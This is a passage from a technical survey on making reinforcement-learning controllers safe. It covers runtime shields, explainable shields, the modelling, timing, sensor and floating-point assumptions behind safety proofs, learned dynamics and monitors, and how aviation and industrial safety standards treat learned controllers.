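Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened, although checking the actions still increased the running time by 2% to 9%. The other eight were harder. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle:

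| Task | State variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375 | 644 |
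| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 8 | 10 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented all of these failures. Even on the oscillator, it overruled less than 2% of the network's five million decisions. The shielded network settled faster than the program alone in all 15 tasks, so keeping the network was worthwhile. But Zhu and colleagues do not give settling times for the networks without a shield, so it is unclear how much the shield reduced performance.

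Some interventions were unnecessary. On the oscillator, 74% of all interventions prevented an unsafe decision. Zhu and colleagues attribute the unnecessary ones to the large penalty for unsafe states, which makes the search favour safety over similarity to the network.

A polynomial of higher degree can describe a larger invariant, but it takes longer to find and to evaluate. In a separate test on the pendulum, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by about a quarter. On the self-driving task, the same change reduced them by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%. For the eight-car platoon, the solver found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

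An engineer can also replace the shield without retraining the network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum heavier, the old network failed 77 times. They produced a new shield in just under ten minutes, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. The new shield prevented the failures with about nine interventions per run.

### Improving the shield during training

Zhu and colleagues build the shield after training, so it cannot prevent accidents while the network is learning, which matters if the network trains on a real machine. A shield built before training could prevent these accidents, but it might be so restrictive that the network never learns better behaviour.

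Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present a method called Revel that updates the shield as the network improves. At every moment the system follows the policy

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

Here f is the network, g is a verified symbolic policy and φ is an invariant of g. P#(s, a) is the set of all states that action a could lead to from state s under worst-case assumptions. The network acts only if every possible next state is in the invariant, whereas Zhu and colleagues' rule checks a single predicted state.

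Training starts from a symbolic policy that an engineer has written and proved safe. It then repeats three steps:

1. *Lift*: train a network f to imitate g.
2. *Update*: improve f with ordinary reinforcement learning while the shield is active. Since g and φ stay the same, every intermediate version is safe.
3. *Project*: find a new symbolic policy that imitates the improved combination of network and shield, and prove it safe with a new invariant.

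The symbolic policy has one linear formula for each region of the state space. During projection, Revel cuts a region in two and fits a new formula to each half. Before changing a formula's coefficients, it proves that every formula with coefficients in a small box around the current ones is safe. It then moves the coefficients towards the network's behaviour and pulls them back if they leave the box. Revel therefore never has to verify the network, which mattered because the verification tools of the time could not verify any of the benchmark networks within half an hour.

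Anderson and colleagues compared Revel on ten tasks with DDPG, a standard training algorithm to which they added a penalty for safety violations, and with CPO, an algorithm designed for safe exploration. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement during training on eight of the tasks. CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run on the pendulum. Revel matched or exceeded DDPG's performance on seven tasks and outperformed a fixed shield on four.

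The paths show why updating the shield helped. In a task with an obstacle, the policy with a fixed shield swerved visibly where the shield intervened, while Revel's policy went around the obstacle smoothly. In a cruise-control task, the fixed shield made the car slow down earlier than necessary, while Revel's car got closer to the one in front before braking.

The proofs were slow. On eight of the ten tasks, building shields took an average of 87% of the training time. In the most extreme case, it took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. The safety requirements covered only a limited time, and the researchers had to build a worst-case model by hand for each task.

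### Explaining why the shield blocks an action

An operator may want to know why a shield overruled the network, but even a shield made from a short program can be hard to read. One of Zhu and colleagues' pendulum programs has three linear formulas, and the invariant for the first is a polynomial with 13 terms. For systems with a finite number of states, a shield is usually a large table of permitted actions.

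*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains such tables with decision trees. The method first calculates the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of a safety violation if the system takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. A state is *safe* if no action exceeds the threshold, *critical* if some but not all do, *dangerous* if all do, and *unsafe* if a violation has already occurred. In a dangerous state, the shield permits only the least risky action.

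The explanation has three levels. One tree assigns each state to its category, using conditions such as the distance to the nearest car. A second tree shows which actions the shield permits in similar states. If the operator asks about a blocked action, a third diagram shows likely sequences of events that lead from it to a violation. In one example, a character crosses a frozen lake with holes and slips in 5% of its moves. The shield blocks a step to the north because the most likely paths from there into a hole alone have a total probability of 8%, above the threshold of 7.5%.

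For a three-lane highway on which the car can change speed, the shield's table has 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes, while the first-level tree has 57 and the second-level trees average 45. In the simplest highway task, a single tree needs only seven nodes, so separate levels help little. The first-level tree classifies every state correctly, whereas a distilled tree can differ from its original. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and have not tested whether people understand them.

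The threshold applies to each action separately. After one risky step the network can take another, so the total risk over a long run on the frozen lake can be much higher than 7.5%. On the highway, Rieder and colleagues set the threshold to zero, which avoids this problem within the model.

### Lost performance and repeated takeovers

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield can restrict a network's actions without reducing its performance. The result applies to a perfect shield, which intervenes only when an action could lead out of the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. If a network reaches the best possible return while training with this shield, and then runs with the same shield, it performs as well as the best safe policy. This is because the shield blocks only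 actions that every safe policy has to avoid anyway.

A shield built from a small verified program is rarely perfect, because its invariant contains only states that the program can handle and for which a solver has found a proof. The shield may therefore block safe actions that would have earned more reward, and the theorem doesn't limit how much reward is lost. A larger invariant or a better backup policy, as in Revel, reduces this loss.

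The network also performs better if it trains with the shield it will later use. *FAITH* (2026) found that the return fell when a policy was trained without its safety filter, because the policy had not adapted to the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one filter for both training and operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions.

A network that has not adapted may keep choosing the same blocked action. In the eight-car platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so 40 failures required 1,080 interventions. On a real machine, frequent switching between two controllers can cause the chattering described earlier. The original Simplex design avoided this by leaving the backup in control until someone re-enabled the complex controller, but it lost the complex controller's performance in the meantime.

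Phan and colleagues instead return control to the network automatically, but under a stricter condition. When the rover is at top speed, its backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another takeover for at least four steps.

They also retrain the network while the backup is in control. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which gave time for about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the original and retrained networks, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs in which the network gave an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less.

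### Larger systems

Zhu and colleagues found invariants for systems with up to 18 state variables, and the method of Rieder and colleagues requires a finite model. One way to handle larger systems is to check the backup during operation instead of proving it safe for a whole region in advance. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes shields that simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state and accept the network's action only if the simulated path stays safe. Such a shield doesn't need a formula for an invariant, but it has to complete the simulation in time at every step.

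*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that run-time checks can make the system safe even when nobody has verified the backup controller beforehand, so the backup can be a neural network too. In simulations with groups of F-16 aircraft, the checks prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

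Another option for large systems is to learn the shield from data. In one test of *FAITH*, a policy with a learned shield had a safety rate of 99.98%, or about one failure in 5,000. Without a proof, this result leaves the same uncertainty about rare failures as testing the network itself.

### A shield has to stay in place

A network can come to depend on its shield. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum in two ways. In the first, the backup's action replaced each unrecoverable action, and the learning algorithm received only the replacement. In the second, the algorithm received the network's own action with a large penalty. When tested without the backup, networks trained the first way failed in all 1,000 runs, taking an unrecoverable action after about 15 steps on average. Networks trained the second way completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The first method left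 the network's unrecoverable actions out of the training data, so the networks did not learn to avoid them.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies with different kinds of shield, learning algorithms and penalties, and concluded that training with a shield always risks making the network dependent on it. Testing the network with the shield switched off can reveal this dependence, as long as the test takes place in simulation.

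Even a network that passes such a test has not itself been proven safe, so engineers cannot remove the shield just because it has not intervened for a long time. The theorem of Oh and colleagues also applies only while the same shield remains active. Permanent backups are acceptable in other complex systems. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

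## What the proof assumes about the physical system

A proof about a deployed tree covers the controller that runs, but only a mathematical model of the machine it controls. Manganaris and colleagues describe choosing a formal model as the first step in removing ambiguity about what a system should do. The proof applies to the machine only if the model has the right equations, sensor readings, timing, starting states and arithmetic.

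Some proofs leave room for small errors. In the one-variable example, the tree moves x by 0.3 towards zero, and x must stay between −0.4 and 0.4. The motor can therefore move x up to 0.1 more or less than the tree commands without taking it out of bounds. With an error of 0.15, x can move from just above zero to about −0.45, so the proof no longer holds.

### Equations that are slightly wrong

The cart-pole proofs are about a simulator. At each step, it moves the cart by 0.02 seconds times the current velocity, ignoring any acceleration during the step. A push accelerates the cart at roughly 10 units per second squared, so a real cart would move about ½ × 10 × 0.02² = 0.002 units further. Alternating pushes largely cancel these errors, but the proofs don't cover them. A real cart also has friction, and its motor doesn't deliver exactly the same force every time.

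Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation of the dynamics in their ten-step proof. They suggest enclosing the true equations between piecewise linear upper and lower bounds instead. The verifier would then consider every motion between the bounds, so it would no longer miss a failure because of approximation error.

Replacing a network with a tree leaves more room for uncertainty about the equations, although it does not make them more accurate. The verifier can compute the tree's action exactly, so it has to widen its sets only for the dynamics.

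### What happens between control steps

Most of the proofs described so far check the state only once per control step, but a machine also moves between steps. If its acceleration never exceeds a and the control period is τ, its position can stray up to aτ²/8 from the straight line between two successive checked positions. For the cart, this limit is about 0.0005 units, which hardly matters on a track that extends 2.4 units each way. With the same acceleration and one decision per second, the limit would be 1.25 units.

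Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, present the first algorithm that checks a tree-controlled system at every moment. It repeats the following steps for each control period:

1. Enclose all the states that the system can pass through during the period, using a polynomial in time plus an error interval (a *Taylor model*).
2. Check this whole set for unsafe states.
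3. Take the set of states at the end of the period and pass it down the tree. If the set lies entirely on one side of a threshold, it follows that branch. Otherwise, cut it in two and enclose each piece in a box.
4. Start the next period from each piece, using the action that the tree chose for it.

If every set at the start of a period lies inside sets from earlier periods, the algorithm has found an invariant, and the proof holds for all time.

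The largest test was a quadrotor with six state variables that has to fly along a corridor for 30 control periods. The researchers copied a network into a tree with 177 nodes and proved that, under the tree's control, the quadrotor reaches the goal without leaving the corridor. They give two running times, 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. Other researchers, working earlier on the original network, had to split the starting region into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each.

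The cart-pole tree in Schilling and colleagues' study has only two tests. It pushes the cart left if the pole leans left by at least 0.014 radians or is falling to the left at 0.201 radians per second or more. Otherwise it pushes right. The algorithm proved that the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06. The paper gives this limit in degrees, but the unit must be radians (about 3.4 degrees), since the tree's first threshold is already 0.8 degrees.

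This tree does not use the cart's position or velocity, and the requirement concerns only the pole's angle. The proof therefore does not rule out the cart running off the track while the pole stays upright. König and colleagues also required the cart to stay on the track, and could not prove any of their cart-pole trees safe for 200 steps.

A small tree is an advantage in continuous time. A general tool that ignored the tree's structure completed four of the 25 control periods on the cart-pole, then got stuck at the first cut. According to Schilling and colleagues, the difficulty depends less on the number of nodes than on how often a set of states straddles a threshold. Their algorithm still failed in a preliminary attempt at a harder cart-pole problem, in which the pole starts hanging down. They also prove that no algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time for every tree-controlled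 system, even when the action alone determines how the state changes.

The proof assumes that the computer acts on time. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that most methods for verifying network controllers assume a fixed control period, and that shortening the period makes verification harder. A late action can invalidate a proof. Suppose the computer in the one-variable example needs a full step to process each reading. From 0.4, the tree moves x to 0.1. The second action still responds to 0.4 and moves x to −0.2. The third action responds to 0.1 and moves x to −0.5, outside the permitted interval.

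### Numbers that the sensors do not supply

A cart-pole tree takes exact positions and velocities as input, but many machines have no sensor for velocity. They commonly estimate it by dividing the difference between successive position readings by the time between them, which magnifies errors. If each angle reading is off by up to 0.001 radians, two readings taken 0.02 seconds apart give an angular velocity that is off by up to 0.1 radians per second, about half of the 0.201 threshold in the two-question tree. A filter can smooth the readings, but it adds delay and has to be part of the model in the proof.

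Cameras make this assumption harder to satisfy. To use a tree like VIPER's Pong tree on a robot with a camera, an engineer has to add a component that extracts the tree's inputs from the image, usually another neural network. This replaces one unverified network with another, and the proof assumes that the new network's output is exact. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, name imperfect perception and uncertain timing as practical limitations of autonomous systems.

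The verifier can include measurement error if the engineer knows a bound on it. For a state within that bound of a threshold, the verifier checks the actions on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the position reading in the one-variable example is off by at most 0.04. A state at 0.04 may then be read as negative, and the tree would move it up to 0.34. The measurement error therefore uses 0.04 of the slack and leaves 0.06 for errors in the motor.

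Trees are more sensitive to such errors than most networks because, as Schilling and colleagues point out, a tree can choose very different actions in similar states, while a network typically chooses similar ones. Camera errors are also hard to bound reliably, because they depend on lighting, weather and unexpected objects. Geng and colleagues could give only statistical bounds for their image-based systems.

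### Starting states and the end of the proof

The cart-pole's starting range is a convention of the simulator. A real cart could start outside that range if someone bumped the machine or the computer restarted while the pole was moving.

The mountain-car proofs of König and colleagues cover only cars that start at rest between positions −0.6 and −0.4. The verifier stops tracking a set of states once every state in it has reached the goal at 0.45, so the proofs don't cover what the car does afterwards. An engineer who wants the car to return for another trip needs a new proof whose starting states include every position and speed at which the first trip can end.

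A proof that uses an invariant has no time limit, and after a disturbance the engineer only has to check whether the current state is still inside the invariant. Small policies make invariants easier to find, but the machine and its operators determine which starting states occur in use.

### Arithmetic on a real computer

Proofs usually treat the policy as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. With standard 64-bit floating-point numbers, a computer that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gets 0, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. A neural network adds up thousands of products, and the order of the additions can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

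Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to give exact answers. They trained ordinary image classifiers and darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change to it would alter the classification. Then they tried tiny random changes within the permitted range. Across 64 images and five ways of running the networks, they found a change that contradicted the proof in 82 of the 320 cases.

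The researchers made these cases as close to the limit as they could. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary does not guarantee a safety margin, because someone who designs the network can magnify the rounding errors.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave a digit classifier extra neurons that detect the precision of the computer's arithmetic through calculations like the one above. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed this kind of manipulation, including several that account for rounding in their own calculations. Those verifiers correctly bound the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds when it runs the network, so the actual output can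 fall outside those bounds.

An honestly trained network has no such neurons, so this result matters most when an engineer receives a network from someone they don't trust. The remedy is to set a fixed precision and order of operations on the machine and have the verifier use the same ones.

Axis-aligned trees avoid nearly all of this because they only compare numbers and never add them, but the verifier and the controller still have to store the numbers in the same format. The 32-bit version of 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a more precise reading between those two values would take a different branch depending on the threshold's format. Formulas and trees with slanted splits do add numbers, but the sums are short and their rounding error is easy to bound.

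Rounding errors in the verifier's calculation of the machine's motion could also make an unsafe policy appear safe. König and colleagues prevent this by rounding the lower limit of every set down and the upper limit up. Rounding can still affect how many steps a proof covers. For pairs of trees that choose the same actions but arrange their questions differently, the average proof covered 63.5 steps in one group and 64.1 in the other.

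### Strategies with no room for error

The proof can treat errors in sensing, motors and arithmetic as bounded disturbances. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) found in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that some strategies that are provably safe in exact arithmetic fail under any disturbance, however small.

The simplest example is a robot that drives towards a wall and cannot reverse. At distance p, it may choose any non-negative speed v that satisfies p − Tv ≥ 0, where T is the length of a control step. This is safe if the robot moves at exactly the chosen speed. But suppose it can move a millimetre per second faster than that. Even if it tries to stop a metre from the wall, it may hit the wall after 1,000 seconds. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, and a proof that covers only ten seconds would not reveal it.

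The solution is to let the robot reverse and to require p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error in its speed. At the wall, the robot then has to back away at speed δ or faster.

Teuber and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then chooses the worst permitted error. A strategy is robust if the controller can always win. A published strategy for adaptive cruise control had already been proved safe for unlimited time, but it was not robust to errors in the acceleration. They changed the strategy and proved it safe when those errors are bounded. They then used the tool Daisy to choose how many bits the network's calculations need to keep the rounding error within the bound.

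*Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* describes a method for systems with linear dynamics that accounts for rounding from the start. One program proposes a controller that stabilises the system, and another searches for an unsafe run, given the controller's limited precision. Whenever the search finds an unsafe run, the first program proposes a new controller, until the method finds a safe one.

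### Learning the equations as formulas

When nobody has equations for a machine, a program can learn them from recorded steps. A neural network could serve as the model, but its approximation errors build up when a verifier follows it over many steps. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, therefore learn short formulas. Their method, VELM, is meant to keep a network safe while it is still training:

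1. Run the current policy on the system and record each state, action and next state.
2. Use symbolic regression to find a formula f that predicts the next state, built from basic arithmetic, sines and cosines.
3. Find the largest prediction error ε in the recorded data. The model then allows any next state within ε of the formula's prediction.
4. Train the network inside this model.
5. Copy the network into a linear controller that has different coefficients for each time step, and adjust it until the verifier can prove it safe in the model for the whole task.
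6. Build a shield that keeps the system inside the linear controller's reachable sets for any prediction error up to ε, with the linear controller as the backup.

VELM then returns to step 1 with the shielded network. In the first round, VELM has no model yet, so the policy runs without protection.

On the cart-pole, VELM learned the simulator's own rule for the next angle, θ + 0.02θ̇, where θ̇ is the angular velocity. Its formula for the angular velocity contains the term 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58). Because 1.58 is close to π/2, this term is nearly 0.3 sin θ, the effect of gravity on a leaning pole. For an upright pole, however, the term is about −0.003 instead of zero, so the model has a slight pull to one side that the simulator lacks. An engineer can spot such an error by reading the formula, which would not be practical with a neural network.

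Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks. It took 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, a method that learns a neural network model and checks only a few steps ahead. VELM had close to zero violations after the first round. On the cart-pole, its shield intervened in 12% of steps, compared with 81% for SPICE. VELM earned about as much reward as unrestricted training on every task except a molecular network with seven state variables, where the shield intervened in 49% of steps. Learning the model took about 9% of the running time, and building the shield took 28%.

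The tests favoured short formulas because the systems being controlled were simulators with short equations. A physical machine with friction, loose joints or turbulent air may not have a short formula that fits. VELM's learned model also predicts the state only at discrete time steps, so safety violations between steps can go unnoticed.

The guarantee depends on δ, an upper limit on the probability that the next state falls outside the model's range. Wang and Zhu prove that the system is safe at step t with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.001, this lower bound is about 82% after 200 steps. Raising it to 99% would require a δ of about 0.00005. If recorded steps were independent draws from the conditions of use, about 20,000 of them would be needed to make the chance of an error larger than any recorded so far that low. They aren't independent, and each new policy leads the system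 into states that the old data may not cover.

### Equations with few terms

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a faster way to learn equations. The engineer supplies a library of possible terms, such as θ, θ², sin θ and the action u. The program fits a weighted sum of these terms to the data, deletes the terms with small weights, and fits the rest again. The method relies on the principle that only a few terms matter, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy (2022)* explains.

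In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) use this method for the dynamics, the reward and the policy. They train a policy network in simulation on the learned equations, collect new data on the real system, and use it to improve the equations. They then approximate the network with a formula that has few terms. They report performance comparable to that of leading algorithms while using far less data, and a final policy orders of magnitude smaller than the network. A verifier would analyse a closed loop in which both the dynamics and the policy are short formulas.

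Zolman and colleagues estimate uncertainty by fitting many models to random selections of the data and comparing their predictions. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement does not bound the error, because all the models can share the same mistake. For example, θ and sin θ differ by less than 0.2% at 0.1 radians from upright. If the data come only from near upright and the library contains only θ, every model fits the data well and their predictions agree. At 1 radian, θ is 19% larger than sin θ, so all the models are wrong there.

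### Noticing when the machine departs from the model

A margin such as ε helps only if the real errors stay within it. A *monitor* can check this while the machine runs by comparing the measured state after each step with the range that the model predicted. VELM includes a simple version of this check and learns a new model only when an observed step falls outside the old model's range.

The ModelPlex tool can automatically derive monitors for systems that have a formal proof. Teuber and colleagues describe a monitor that takes the variables before and after a control decision and accepts the change only if the proved strategy allows it. A similar monitor can check the machine's motion against the equations assumed in the proof.

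In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) added monitors to reinforcement learning to check whether the system's observed motion fits the model. While it does, the learner may choose only actions that the proof covers. If the motion stops fitting the model, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try other actions. They also proposed rewarding the learner for steering the system back to states in which the model is accurate.

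Even if the policy is a large network, a short formula is useful here because the computer can evaluate it at every step. A wide margin makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder, while a narrow one causes more alarms, some due to sensor noise alone.

A monitor also reacts only after a step has gone wrong. Suppose the monitor in the one-variable example raises an alarm when x lands more than 0.05 from its predicted position. The invariant tolerates errors of up to 0.1, so if the motor wears out gradually, the alarm comes while x is still safe. But if the motor suddenly moves x by 0.2 too much, x can land at −0.5 before the monitor can detect the error. Even a timely alarm helps only if there is a safe response, such as an emergency brake that an engineer has proved safe for a much wider range of conditions than the normal controller.

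## What safety standards ask for, and which learned controllers are in use

An engineer who has proved a small policy safe still has to convince whoever approves the machine. Authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve aircraft, and independent assessors often approve factory equipment. As of December 2026, neither aviation authority has a finished standard for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but existing rules and drafts show what kinds of evidence would count.

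### How aviation approves software

Aviation assigns each software component a level from A to E based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level E covers those with no effect on safety. For ordinary software, the standard DO-178C requires an unbroken chain from the aircraft's requirements to the code, so that reviewers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. At levels A and B, testers must also exercise every branch of the code.

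Learned models break this chain. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their planned joint standard for machine learning, explains that people cannot directly understand a complex learned model. They also cannot trace its details to what the aircraft needs, because a machine produced those details. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, adds that branch testing becomes meaningless. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

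A decision tree makes branch testing meaningful again. VIPER's Pong tree has 769 nodes, so it has 385 leaves, and covering every branch takes at least 385 test cases. A person can also follow how the tree reaches any decision.

Traceability is harder to restore. The small cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues pushes left when the pole falls to the left at 0.201 radians per second or more. An algorithm found that threshold, which doesn't come from any requirement. A reviewer can see what the tree does on each side of the threshold, but not why it is 0.201 rather than 0.25. A proof partly makes up for this by showing that the whole tree meets the requirement.

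Aviation regulators already accept such proofs for ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, describes how formal analysis can replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the applicant must justify every assumption and still run some tests on the target computer. A decision tree translated into if-then statements looks like ordinary software, and the FAA prefers to use existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate. It is unclear whether an authority would accept thresholds set by an algorithm under these rules.

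### Where reinforcement learning stands in the drafts

The alternative is to seek approval for the tree as a machine-learning component, under rules that are still being developed. Most of these rules address *supervised learning* first, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its guidance, a concept paper that it describes as neither definitive nor detailed. In November 2025, it proposed rules on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments on it until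 August.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Learning methods covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Mainly supervised, some unsupervised |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard, Issue 1 | Draft | Supervised, with no learning in service |
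| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | Initially, models that no longer learn in service |

The joint standard matters most in the long run because both authorities could adopt it, as they did with DO-178C. Its committee had to deal with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, and in August 2025 it planned to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a separate report, due on 30 June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. SAE International and EUROCAE intend to cover reinforcement learning itself in the standard's second issue.

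Fitting a tree to a network's recorded actions is supervised learning, so a distilled tree may fit the first issue. The planned rules also call for evidence that the data, including the labels, are correct. Here the labels are the actions of an unverified network, so the applicant would have to justify them or persuade the authority that a proof about the finished tree makes this unnecessary.

The draft standard covers learned components only up to level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept none at level A or B. If an authority classified a tree as machine learning, these limits would exclude it from the functions where a failure does the most harm and a proof is most useful. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to argue that the tree is ordinary software.

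### Which item the evidence has to concern

EASA distinguishes the *trained model*, which the learning process produces, from the *inference model*, which runs on the aircraft. The applicant must test both. The tests of the inference model include its performance, stability under sensor noise and robustness in adverse conditions, followed by tests on the target computer with the real sensor interfaces. The applicant must also examine differences between the training and target platforms, such as different mathematical libraries.

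If the network controls the aircraft, a proof about a tree derived from it covers the wrong item. EASA lets engineers convert a model to another format, but they must verify that the conversion has not harmed the properties they defined. Turning a network into a tree that disagrees with it in 2% of states goes well beyond a change of format. Under the same guidance, engineers who make a change that affects a model's behaviour, such as pruning, must return to the learning stage and assess the model again.

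According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the joint standard emphasises the development process over evaluating the deployed item. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a model, including its expected error, confidence in its output and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

Such rules are hard to apply to reinforcement learning. Precision, another of the six, measures how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data, but reinforcement learning has no list of correct actions to compare with. For a distilled tree, the only expected output available is the network's action, so precision would measure the tree's fidelity to the network, which does not establish safety.

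Surrogates have an accepted role as explanations. Bezzecchi and colleagues list rule extraction from neural networks among the techniques that can help an applicant meet EASA's explainability requirements. An engineer could therefore submit a tree to help an assessor understand the network, and base the safety argument on other evidence.

When the tree itself is the deployed controller, the proof covers the controller in use, and the network is part of the training process. EASA prefers applicants to rely on that process as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed model it produces. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without checking it, the tool should be qualified in proportion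 to the risk. By the same reasoning, the verifier would need more scrutiny than the network, because a bug in the verifier could cause it to report an unsafe tree as proved safe.

The closest match for a shield is ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft systems that contain a complex function. It describes how to keep that function within safe limits with a monitor and a trusted backup. The engineer must then produce the strongest evidence for the monitor and the backup, which can both be small.

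### How much a proof counts

EASA calls formal methods promising for showing that a learned model is robust, but considers them limited in current research to local evaluations, which check one decision around a given input. Proofs about whole runs of small trees, like the mountain-car proofs of König and colleagues, go further, but only for simple systems with known equations. For the step from trained to inference model, EASA does expect applicants to need specific verification methods, such as formal ones.

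The joint draft takes a statistical view of safety. Its committee states that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". An applicant with a complete proof would still have to supply the error measurements the standard requires, with the proof as additional evidence.

EASA also allows applicants to choose a simpler model with a larger average error if it meets the performance targets, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better. The agency has noticed that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, which includes hand-written rules.

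The FAA's first agreed route for a neural network was for a Collins Aerospace project to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a compact network. The company documented the network's design and intended operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results, and it and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no surrogate or formal proof. The function is at level D, the second lowest, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

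Researchers have proposed requirements specifically for reinforcement learning. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* bases them on the algorithm, its safety-criticality and its degree of autonomy, and specifies the evidence an applicant should present, but the proposal has no official force. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence.

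### Factory and process equipment

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, applies to industrial machinery. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at level 4. It advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above, and does not specifically address reinforcement learning. As in aviation, the final validation covers the safety system that the plant will use.

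ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, fills part of the gap with non-binding guidance. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review the first class under existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A tree of a few dozen nodes could plausibly belong to the first class, while a deep network would at best belong to the second. The report also discusses supervising an AI component with a conventional function that keeps the system within safe limits, which is the idea behind a shield.

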